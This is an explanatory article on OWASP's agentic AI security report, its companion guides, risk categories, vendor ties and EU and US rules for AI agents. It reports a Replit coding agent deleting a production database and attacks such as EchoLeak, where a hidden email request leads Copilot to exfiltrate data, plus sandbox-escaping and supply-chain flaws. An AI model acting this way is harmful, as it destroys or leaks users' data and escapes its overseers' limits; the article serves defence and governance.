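# OWASP's State of Agentic AI Security and Governance Report (2025)

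## The report, its authors and OWASP's other guides

The *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* surveys the frameworks, regulations, standards and tools that organisations can use to secure and oversee AI agents. An AI agent here is a system in which a language model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out, with some degree of independence. The report's publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is best known for its Top 10 list of security risks in web applications. OWASP released the first edition in August 2025 and replaced it with a second in June 2026.

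OWASP does its AI work in the GenAI Security Project. The project began with a Top 10 list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), which Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains is the counterpart to OWASP's original list for web applications. It now runs eight initiatives, on subjects from data security to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). OWASP (2026) put the project's membership at more than 30,000 in September 2026, counting members on LinkedIn. Hundreds of people contribute to its guidance on agents through the Agentic Security Initiative (ASI). John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario co-lead the ASI, which produces the *State* report.

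### Two editions and the people behind them

OWASP's page for *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 1.0* (2025) is dated August 5, 2025. OWASP describes the report there as a practical guide for developers, security professionals and decision-makers, covering frameworks, governance models and regulatory standards around the world. Joshua Beck, an application security architect who contributed to the report, describes its aim more narrowly, as guidance for "C-suite level" security professionals. This summary of the 2025 edition relies on OWASP's description and later accounts, not the full text, so it doesn't include a chapter outline.

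OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* repeats the earlier edition's description word for word, and its page has no date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) dates it to June 3, 2026, the day before one of the edition's leaders presented it at a conference. The content changed considerably. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition includes documented flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. Zenity's *AMA Webinar* (2026), an invitation to a discussion with the authors, also lists an incident tracker, a revised classification of agents, a maturity model for companies adopting them, and new sections on agent identity and the supply chain.

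Rock Lambros, Ariel Fogel and Evgeniy Kokuykin led the 2026 edition, according to *Publications & standards*, a page published by Lambros's firm, RockCyber. Lambros and Kokuykin also belong to the initiative's nine-member core team. An expert review board of eleven sits above that team, with members from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco, among others.

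The initiative's list of ten risk categories for agents, the Agentic Top 10, shows most clearly how it turns volunteers' work into a finished document. Members met online and in London, Las Vegas, Athens and Tel Aviv to start condensing an earlier, longer catalogue of threats. They published a draft, received thousands of comments and had the review board check the result. The reported number of contributors varies. OWASP (2025) credited input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, while Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, thanked hundreds of contributors. It is not clear from OWASP's descriptions of the *State* report whether it went through equally heavy review.

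Many of the people involved sell security for agents. Kokuykin is chief executive of HiveTrace, which builds guardrails and testing tools, according to CyberRisk Alliance's *Evgeniy Kokuykin*. HiveTrace advertises its place in OWASP's 2025 guide to security products. Fogel works for the vendor Pillar Security, and the chief technology officer of Zenity, another vendor, sits on the review board. This is hard to avoid in such a young field, where vendors have seen many of the attacks first-hand. The reviewers from NIST and the Turing Institute have no product to promote. The vendors' interests are relevant wherever an OWASP document recommends buying a kind of tool. OWASP offers its guidance free under a Creative Commons licence, without any warranty of accuracy, and nobody is legally required to follow it.

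### The basic concepts

Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent takes actions on the way to its answer. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an agent as acting over several steps, with a language model making the decisions and a local memory helping it to use tools. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request, for example the name of an email tool with an address and a message. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it chooses its next step. In a multi-agent system, a central agent often splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents.

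Most developers use an agent framework, a software library or platform such as LangGraph or CrewAI, instead of writing this loop from scratch. A governance framework, by contrast, is a set of rules or practices for overseeing AI in an organisation, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Someone who wants to offer a tool runs an MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can find and call the tool. The agent's owner is then trusting someone else's code. Help Net Security gives the example of postmark-mcp, a package whose makers released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that sent users' data elsewhere.

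Prompt injection means planting text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. According to Help Net Security, this works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document reach the model as one stream of tokens (small units of text), and there is no reliable way to mark some as commands and the rest as data. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends a company an email with a hidden request to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot treats the hidden request as part of the task and sends the material out using the employee's permissions, even though the employee hasn't clicked on anything suspicious.

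A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one software flaw, which gives vendors, researchers and scanning tools a shared reference for it. CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in widely used MCP software that let attackers run code remotely, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The system works well for bugs that a vendor can patch, but less well for prompt injection, because a patch may block one route of attack in one product while the underlying model still processes commands and data in the same stream.

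### Which guide serves which job

The *State* report suits readers who want an overview and the rules that apply. Most of OWASP's other guides are more technical and are often more useful for a specific task.

| Job | OWASP document | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how someone could attack an agent | Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | February 2025; version 1.1, December 2025 |
| Building an agent | Securing Agentic Applications | July 2025; version 2, November 2026 |
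| Choosing security products | AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI | Quarterly; one issue covers Q3 2025 |
| Practising attack and defence | FinBot | By December 2025 |
| Deciding which risks to tackle first | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 |
| Getting an overview of the field and its rules | State of Agentic AI Security and Governance | August 2025; version 2.01, June 2026 |
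| Securing any application built on a language model | Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | August 2026 |
| Checking an agent's actions while it runs | Agent Control Standard | September 2026 |

*Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* is the foundational guide in the family, and the Agentic Top 10 grew out of it. It is a reference for threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. The guide is also used outside OWASP. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft cites it in its work on how agents fail, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both it and the Agentic Top 10 among its references.

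Developers will get more from *Securing Agentic Applications*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*, the first version covers agents from architecture to deployment and gives concrete advice, such as using the OAuth 2.0 standard for permissions, scanning third-party packages for flaws and running agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what they can damage). OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, released on November 10, 2026, covers single-agent and multi-agent systems and is now the version to use. Developers can also test their skills on FinBot, a capture-the-flag exercise in which players attack a practice application. OWASP has published a walkthrough of a FinBot challenge in which the player manipulates the agent's goal.

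The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers the language model and the software around it, whether or not the system is an agent. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection still heads the 2026 list, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. It rose from sixth in the 2025 list, which brings the LLM list closer in focus to the agentic one.

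Lambros and Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, also tested this edition's expert ranking against recorded incidents. They labelled 6,639 incidents from public databases, built a ranking from them and compared the two. Agreement was weak. RockCyber reports a Cohen's kappa near 0.20 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), with a 90% interval that included zero. Lambros nonetheless concludes that the expert ranking "holds up" after a further test with four AI classifiers. Both analysts helped to write the list, and their study was exploratory, not an official OWASP release. Public databases record some kinds of failure far better than others, so the low kappa does not show that the experts were wrong, but it does suggest treating the exact order of an OWASP Top 10 as informed opinion. The Agentic Top 10 has had no comparable test.

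The Agent Control Standard is a specification for software, while the other documents are mostly advice for people. It requires an agent to stop for a check when it is about to call a tool, write to its memory or start another agent. A second program, the "Guardian Agent", then allows, denies or modifies the step. The system also logs what happened and keeps an inventory of the components the agent has picked up. Lambros leads this work too, and OWASP received the standard as a donation. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) came out alongside it and maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 outside frameworks, for teams that already report against one of them.

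### The ten categories of the Agentic Top 10

Later OWASP documents, including the 2026 edition, refer to these categories by number. The 2025 edition came out four months before the list, so it could not have used the final version.

- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker's text replaces the agent's objective with the attacker's own.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a tool it has permission to use, but in a harmful way, such as deleting valid records as "old".
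- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent acts with credentials or permissions that it inherited and should not have.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a poisoned tool, model, prompt or MCP server, often loaded while the agent is running, changes what it does.
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code, for instance because a web page told it to download a script.
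- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory or in documents it retrieves, and this skews later tasks, sometimes weeks afterwards.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: agents exchange messages without proper authentication or encryption, so an attacker can forge, alter or replay them.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one error or malicious signal spreads through connected agents as each acts on the output of the last.
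- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation sounds authoritative.
- ASI10, Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its purpose, through drift or compromise, and behaves like a hostile insider.

The categories overlap considerably. OWASP's own mapping links prompt injection to six of the ten, and a single attack such as EchoLeak involves both a hijacked goal and a misused tool. The evidence for the categories is also uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote at the launch that "these are not theoretical risks", but they named an actual case for only six, with none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. Some of the six were researchers' demonstrations, such as the Auto-GPT attack that illustrates ASI05. Others did real damage, such as the ASI10 case, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database in 2025 with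 no attacker involved.

In an outside study published in March 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared how well sixteen security frameworks, including the work of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, cover threats specific to multi-agent systems. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and used a generative AI model to propose threats from it, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed these. The final list had 193 threats in nine categories, and the team scored every framework against each threat on a three-point scale. OWASP's initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and the highest score for the design phase. A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI did better on development and operation.

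That score was for the initiative's list of risks, not the *State* report, which is a survey and would be ill-suited to such a comparison. The ranking itself also warrants caution. Nguyen and colleagues write that no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category, which cannot be true if "coverage" means the same thing there as in the 65.3%, since an overall average cannot exceed every one of its parts. They also told the model to leave out risks that NIST's publications already addressed, which would lower the score of any NIST framework in the comparison and make its rivals, including OWASP's, look better.

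## Listing agents, threats and security tools

To secure its agents, a company needs to know which agents it has, what could go wrong with them and what protection is available. In 2025 OWASP spread this information over several documents. When it launched the Agentic Top 10, OWASP described the 2025 State of Agentic AI Security and Governance report as a guide to governance and regulation, and the Solutions Landscape as its map of tools. The report's 2026 edition includes a scheme for classifying agents and a survey of popular projects, both of which help a company list its agents.

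### What OWASP had catalogued by 2025

OWASP's descriptions of the 2025 edition don't name any agent framework, protocol or product, so they don't show which ones the report listed or what it concluded about each. The initiative's other work gives a fair idea of the field the report examined.

OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* page highlights the agent frameworks LangGraph, AutoGPT and CrewAI, along with the agent features of Meta's Llama 3 model. The initiative already covered threats in *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*. OWASP covered security products in a Q3 2025 issue of the Landscape and a *Solutions Reference Guide* for the second and third quarters. The guide matched risks to open-source and commercial products, and OWASP's *AI Security Solution Landscape* page calls it "vendor-agnostic".

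Sotiropoulos assessed the protocols in January 2026, five months after the 2025 edition. Besides MCP, he listed A2A and ACP, which agents use to communicate with each other. Their adoption was nearly universal, even among payment companies. Registries, which record what an agent is and who it belongs to, were less mature. Their standards had strong support, but the implementations were weak. Some platforms, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, combine a registry with access rules and audit logs. Sotiropoulos considered these valuable, but proprietary and incomplete. A company with agents on two such platforms would probably still have to keep its own list.

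### Classifying an agent

The 2026 edition sorts agents in four ways. VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* and an article in Cyber Security News (2026), *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools*, together describe all four.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What is the agent for? | Enterprise work, coding, serving clients, personal use, infrastructure and operations |
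| How did someone build it? | With an orchestration framework, on a low-code platform, as a custom agent, as an agent-based service |
| How does it combine with other agents? | Single agent, multi-agent system, distributed chain, agent that starts other agents |
| How independent is it? | Supervised, semi-autonomous, fully autonomous |

An agent's purpose largely determines where a failure would do damage. Client-facing agents are exposed to abuse by the public and can get a company into trouble with regulators. Infrastructure agents can disrupt cloud services and even a company's incident response systems. Personal agents often reach work devices as shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval.

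For example, a company's developers might run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on their laptops. Its type is coding, so it puts at risk the company's code repositories, its cloud accounts and the automated systems that test and release its software. The company bought the agent ready-made, so "agent-based service" is the closest fit for how it was built. If the company had written its own coding agent with LangGraph, the category would be "orchestration framework".

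Composition depends on the setup. A developer who runs one session has a single agent, but if that session starts helper agents, it belongs in the last class. OWASP's survey labels Claude Code semi-autonomous, but this can vary too. A developer who approves every command is in effect supervising it, while one who leaves it running overnight has something closer to a fully autonomous agent. It therefore makes sense to classify each deployment as well as each product.

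The inventory also needs facts that the classification leaves out. VPNCentral recommends recording who owns each agent, which account it uses to access systems, which tools and files it can use, and how to stop it in an emergency. The account matters a great deal for Claude Code, because an agent that uses a senior developer's credentials can do anything that developer can do.

### The survey of 53 projects

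The 2026 edition surveys 53 agent projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site for programmers, as of April 2026. Of these, 28 are coding agents, including the five fastest-growing projects (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cline and Aider). A survey of GitHub will favour programmers' tools, and it can't cover products that companies don't publish there, such as Microsoft's Copilot. The survey is therefore useful for identifying which open projects need watching, but it doesn't reliably show the mix of agents in a typical company.

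Seven of the projects release new versions at least daily. The quickest, cua, averaged one every eight hours. If a security team took a week to approve a version of cua, about 21 newer ones would be out by then. Help Net Security points out that the usual tools for checking third-party code were not designed for this pace.

The survey also counts security advisories, public notices in which a project's maintainers describe a flaw and usually its fix. The workflow automation platform n8n had the most, with 57. Claude Code had 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11.

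An advisory appears only if someone finds and reports a flaw and the maintainers decide to publish it, so advisory counts don't reliably show which products are least safe. Popular projects have more people looking for flaws, and diligent maintainers publish more of what they learn. A project with no advisories may be very secure, or nobody may have checked it. According to VPNCentral, the number of advisories in the survey seemed to be tied to adoption and community activity as well as to how autonomous a product is.

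Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference in advisory counts either. n8n and AutoGPT each had about 183,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, yet n8n had nearly four times as many advisories. Cyber Security News reports that n8n has been in development for six years and has had more than 570 releases, so researchers have had plenty of code to examine and plenty of time to do it. n8n might also have more flaws, but we can't tell from the count alone.

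Press coverage of these numbers is also imprecise. Cyber Security News calls Claude Code's 22 advisories "published CVEs", but a project can publish an advisory without getting a CVE number for it. It also describes AutoGPT as fully autonomous, while Help Net Security says all five projects with the most advisories are semi-autonomous frameworks or coding agents. For someone choosing a product, advisory counts are less useful than knowing how quickly the maintainers fixed serious flaws and whether the version in use includes those fixes.

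### From plausible threats to recorded incidents

OWASP was already recording incidents by 2025, so Zenity's claim that most agent risks were "still hypothetical" that year is a little too simple. In its *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report* for the first quarter of 2026, OWASP (2026) says it had been publishing quarterly lists of major incidents for two years.

The round-up covers January 1 to April 11, 2026. It matches each incident to the Agentic Top 10 and the LLM list, and to a CVE where there is one, so a team can look up what has happened to agents like its own. Anyone can submit an incident. OWASP says the round-up isn't meant to be exhaustive, and a risk category may have few entries only because companies rarely notice or report those attacks.

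Prompt injection is still the most common element in attacks on agents. Since no filter stops it reliably, practitioners try to limit the damage a fooled agent can do. Help Net Security describes two rules of thumb for this. The researcher Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A single injected prompt can make an agent with all three leak data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns this warning into a limit by allowing an agent at most two of these properties unless a person checks and approves what it does.

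Claude Code in the earlier example could easily have all three. It reads the company's private code, it may open web pages or packages written by strangers, and it can send data over the network. Under Meta's rule, the company would have to have a person supervise the agent or remove one of the three, perhaps by restricting the agent's internet access.

Approval and isolation can both fail. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, let an attacker who tampered with the agent's environment turn harmless-looking commands into malicious ones. Users had pre-approved those commands, so Cursor ran them without asking, and the safeguard made the attack easier. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532, let the agent's own output change the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it.

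In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM through its supply chain. LiteLLM is a software package that connects programs to language models, and dozens of agent frameworks rely on it, including CrewAI and Microsoft's GraphRAG. A compromised build system at the security company Aqua Security exposed the credential for publishing LiteLLM, and the attackers used it to publish two versions with a backdoor on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. These versions were available for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims.

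Accounts differ on how much of the attack ran without people. Help Net Security attributes it to an automated program called hackerbot-claw, which had exploited badly configured build systems in other open-source projects the month before, and says it needed no human direction after launch. If so, defenders should expect such attacks to take less effort and become more frequent. The immediate lessons are the same either way, because the attack relied on a stolen credential and on users who installed updates straight away.

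A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided this backdoor. It would also get urgent security fixes a day late, so it needs a way to install those sooner. A company may also not know it is exposed, since it might list CrewAI in its inventory without realising that LiteLLM comes with it. The 2026 edition recommends an AI software bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets, frameworks, connectors and MCP servers that a system uses. OWASP (2026) offers a free tool for generating one.

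### How the Solutions Landscape lists products

The Landscape consists of quarterly documents and an online directory. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026) sorts open-source and commercial products by the stage of an agent's life at which a company would use them, and indicates which threats each one addresses. The directory has the same aim but is easier to search. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* page lists 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones, with 84 entries under agentic security. Testing and evaluation has the most entries of any stage, with 110, and release has the fewest, with 23.

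A product can appear under several stages. In an earlier version of the directory, OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, Cisco's entry covers five stages, from development to governance. That version also lists free tools, including HarmBench and Meta's CyberSecEval, both for testing and evaluation. It labels products with risk codes from the 2023 LLM list, which is now two editions old. Users can also sort the newer directory by the Agentic Top 10.

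A company fills in a form to get listed. OWASP says it reviews submissions for accuracy and will reject any description that mentions competing products or includes "competitive positioning". It doesn't say that anyone tests the products. In the directory, OWASP states that the list is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement.

Many of the descriptions read like advertising. Fiddler AI promises "the industry's fastest guardrails", and the company Alice says its product uses the world's largest dataset of its kind. These claims seem to break the ban on competitive positioning. Aqua Security is also listed. The LiteLLM incident is not in itself a reason to avoid Aqua's products, but a buyer clearly can't judge from a listing how well a vendor protects its own systems.

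The directory is therefore useful for finding out which tools exist, especially free ones, which don't have sales teams to promote them. But it can't show which product works best. OWASP's separate guide to judging AI red teaming vendors includes criteria and would be a better starting point for choosing one.

### The vendors' influence

An obvious objection is that security vendors help fund the project and write its guidance, then appear in its product listings. Sponsorship costs $7,500 to $35,000 a year, depending on the level and the size of the company, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* page. In return, a sponsor's logo can appear in every document the project produces, and the sponsor can hold joint webinars with the project, according to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*. OWASP says that sponsorship does not affect how it governs the project.

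NeuralTrust and Straiker both have agent security products in the directory, and they also sponsor the project and say they contribute to its guidance. In April 2025, before that year's edition came out, OWASP (2025) announced nine new sponsors, including the vendors Trend Micro, Cobalt and SplxAI.

The people who led the 2026 edition also have ties to the AI security market. Besides running RockCyber, Lambros is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, according to OWASP's *Core Team Member* page. Like Fogel and Kokuykin, he works for a company that sells security for agents. Zenity's invitation to meet the authors ends with an offer of a product demonstration. OWASP seems comfortable with its commercial role. In March 2026 it named five former sponsors that larger security firms had bought, and cited the acquisitions as a sign of its part in "shaping the AI security market".

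OWASP does have safeguards. Anyone can join the work. OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor* says that a document typically goes through four rounds of drafting and review, and that volunteers can join at any stage. Published documents name their contributors and reviewers, so readers can look up who employs them. OWASP's *Project Governance* also commits the project to publishing its major decisions.

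Most decisions don't need a formal vote. Under a rule called lazy consensus, a proposal can go ahead if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours. The process is open to everyone, but it favours people with time to follow the discussion, and a vendor may be paying its staff to do that. In a formal vote, only the votes of initiative leaders, the core management team and the board are binding.

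Outside review is probably the stronger protection. Three members of the Agentic Security Initiative's review board work for NIST or the Alan Turing Institute, and Sotiropoulos lists JPMorgan and Airbus among the organisations consulted on the Agentic Top 10. Such companies would mostly be buying this kind of security, so they have good reason to object to advice that only helps the sellers. However, project leaders decide whether to set up a review board, so not every OWASP document will have had one.

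OWASP's formal policy, *Conflict of Interest* (2024), requires all participants to declare conflicts and step away from the discussions they affect. Its detailed procedures for disclosure and a vote apply only to directors, officers, employees and members of committees with powers from the board, and deal with financial interests in companies that do business with OWASP. If a volunteer from a company that sells guardrails drafted a chapter recommending them, the general rule would apply, but the detailed procedures normally wouldn't.

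The objection is a good one, but it applies more to the guidance's emphasis than to its facts. Readers can check a CVE or an incident for themselves, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a document recommends constant monitoring because that works best or because several of its authors sell it. The directory doesn't rank products, and no sponsor has visibly bought a better place in it.

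Sotiropoulos recommends giving agents fewer tools, pinning the versions of the software they use and requiring approval for individual actions. A company can often do all of this with what it already has, but most companies would have to buy the "intent firewalls" he also recommends. It makes sense to start with the free measures, then use the Landscape to fill the remaining gaps. Before paying for a product, a buyer can ask the vendor to show it stopping an attack on the buyer's own agent.

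## Finding the laws and standards that apply

Once a company has listed its agents, it can work out which rules apply to each one based on where the company operates, what the agent does, and whether the company built or bought the agent.

OWASP's descriptions of the 2025 edition don't name any particular law. The edition is also dated, because the EU has since rewritten its timetable for AI rules. According to Help Net Security, the 2026 edition tracks 42 regulatory instruments in 10 jurisdictions. Zenity lists the regulatory landscape as a new section in the 2026 edition, but the 2025 edition already covered regulation, so this was probably an expansion.

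### Binding laws and voluntary guidance

The EU has no law specifically for AI agents. The law firm Steptoe explains in *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* that several existing laws apply to them at once. The main one is the AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also lists the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the revised Product Liability Directive, among others. Financial firms must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). All of these laws are binding, but few companies will be subject to every one.

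The US has no comparable federal law. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and most binding rules come from the states. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover developers of the most powerful models.

The guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released on January 22, 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before deploying it, keep people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users use it responsibly. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, from February 2026, is a programme for developing standards, so it doesn't give companies requirements to follow. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on agents in May 2026.

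*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which compares frameworks for use in audits, finds that OWASP's work, AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile all cover agents directly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) calls Singapore's framework the only one dedicated to agentic AI, which is too strong if frameworks from private organisations count.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, is also voluntary, but a customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

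### The EU AI Act's timetable

The AI Act takes effect in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- February 2, 2025: the first bans on particular uses of AI, such as social scoring.
- August 2, 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
- August 2, 2026: most of the remaining rules, and the start of enforcement.
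- December 2, 2026: further bans, and a transparency rule for certain content-generating systems that were already on the market before August 2026.
- December 2, 2027: rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.
- August 2, 2028: rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, listed in Annex I.

The last two dates are new. When OWASP published the 2025 edition, the Annex III rules were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A compliance plan based on the old timetable would therefore have the wrong deadline for high-risk agents. The deadline for the transparency rules that apply to most chatbots hasn't changed.

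Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in development. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give companies this presumption, so an ISO certificate can help organise the work but doesn't show that an agent complies with the Act.

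### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Help Net Security cites four reporting deadlines from the 2026 edition as a sign that "regulators are counting in hours". The deadlines apply to very different organisations and are counted from different moments.

| Law | Deadline | Who has to report | What starts the clock | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | 4 hours | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | The firm classifies an incident as major | Since January 17, 2025 |
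| NIS2 (EU) | 24 hours, for an early warning | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Through national laws, due by October 17, 2024 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | Large developers of frontier models | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | From January 1, 2027 |
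| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Developers of frontier models | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Since January 1, 2026 |

DORA's four-hour deadline starts only after a firm has assessed the incident. To stop firms from delaying that assessment, DORA also requires them to give notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The first notice can be short, with fuller reports to follow. NIS2 is similar, with a fuller notification due within 72 hours.

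The two American laws don't apply to a company that only deploys an agent. SB 53 applies to developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few companies can afford. It also covers only a narrow set of incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so it would not have covered the Replit agent's deletion of a production database. New York changed the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it, so older summaries may describe different duties.

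Developers make these reports to the state, not to their customers. A company that wants to be told about problems with the model behind its agent would need to require this in its contract with the supplier.

### Example: a bank's customer-service agent

Suppose a bank in the EU builds an agent to answer customers' questions. The agent can look up accounts, change addresses and block lost cards. It runs on another company's language model, which the bank pays to use, and customers see it under the bank's name.

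**The bank's role under the AI Act.** The Act separates providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their name, from deployers, who use one. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that both have obligations. The bank is probably the provider of the agent, even though it didn't make the model. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* warns that a model supplier's compliance work doesn't cover an agent that another company builds on the model. If the bank had bought a finished agent and used it unchanged, it would normally be a deployer, and the seller would be the provider.

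The bank's agent answers questions and blocks cards. Neither use is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the main duty is transparency. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That rule has applied since August 2, 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began the same day. With some exceptions, providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. If the bank launched its agent before August 2026, it had until December 2 to add this marking.

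More requirements apply if the bank lets the agent assess who should get a loan. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. From December 2, 2027, the agent would need risk management, logs, human oversight and protection against attacks, among other things. A small change to a product can make it high-risk. An agent that only collects loan applications and passes them to an employee may not be high-risk, but it almost certainly would be if it also scored the applicants. A bank that had bought the agent could become its provider by changing its purpose in this way.

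**GDPR** applies because the agent handles personal data. The bank needs a legal basis for each use and should give the agent only the data it needs. It also needs a contract with the model supplier if the supplier processes that data on its behalf. People have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Refusing a loan would count as such a decision, but changing an address at a customer's request is unlikely to. The bank must report a data leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Commission proposed a longer deadline in November 2025, so the bank should check whether the 72-hour limit still applies.

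**DORA** is the most demanding law for the bank's security team. It covers all the technology a bank relies on, so it applies to the agent even though it doesn't mention agents. The bank has to manage the risks, test its systems, keep a register of its technology suppliers and include certain terms in their contracts. The register would include the model supplier.

An attacker might use prompt injection to make the agent send out thousands of customers' account details. If the bank notices at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m., its first notice under DORA is due by 7 p.m. that day. If it doesn't classify the incident until 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the notice is due by 9 a.m., because the 24-hour limit comes before the four-hour one. Either way, the GDPR notice is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The agent's logs need to be good enough for staff to work out within hours which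 customers the leak affected.

**NIS2** covers banking, but DORA's more specific rules replace NIS2's requirements on risk management and incident reporting. The bank therefore doesn't have to send a separate NIS2 early warning for the same incident.

**Product law.** The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and devices sold in the EU. It would matter if the bank sold its agent to other banks as a software product, but not if the bank only used the agent to serve its own customers. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses. A customer who lost money because of the agent would usually have to rely on banking or contract law.

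**Banking law.** Existing rules on payments and consumer credit apply whether a person, a form or an agent serves the customer. If the bank later allowed the agent to make payments, for example, it would still have to refund most payments that a customer hadn't authorised, even if the agent was at fault.

The American laws in the table put no duties on this bank, though they may apply to the company that trained its model. A retailer with the same agent would not be subject to DORA or most banking law, and it might fall outside NIS2 as well. It would then have far fewer security duties, even if its agent were just as easy to fool.

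### Whether existing rules cover agents

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (May 2026) argues that current rules barely address agents. It states that the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 contain no references to "agent", "agentic" or autonomous AI systems. The paper also says that rules designed around the content AI produces don't fully cover the risks of systems that act. It cites Anthropic's report of a cyber-espionage campaign in which Claude Code carried out 80–90% of the operations on its own.

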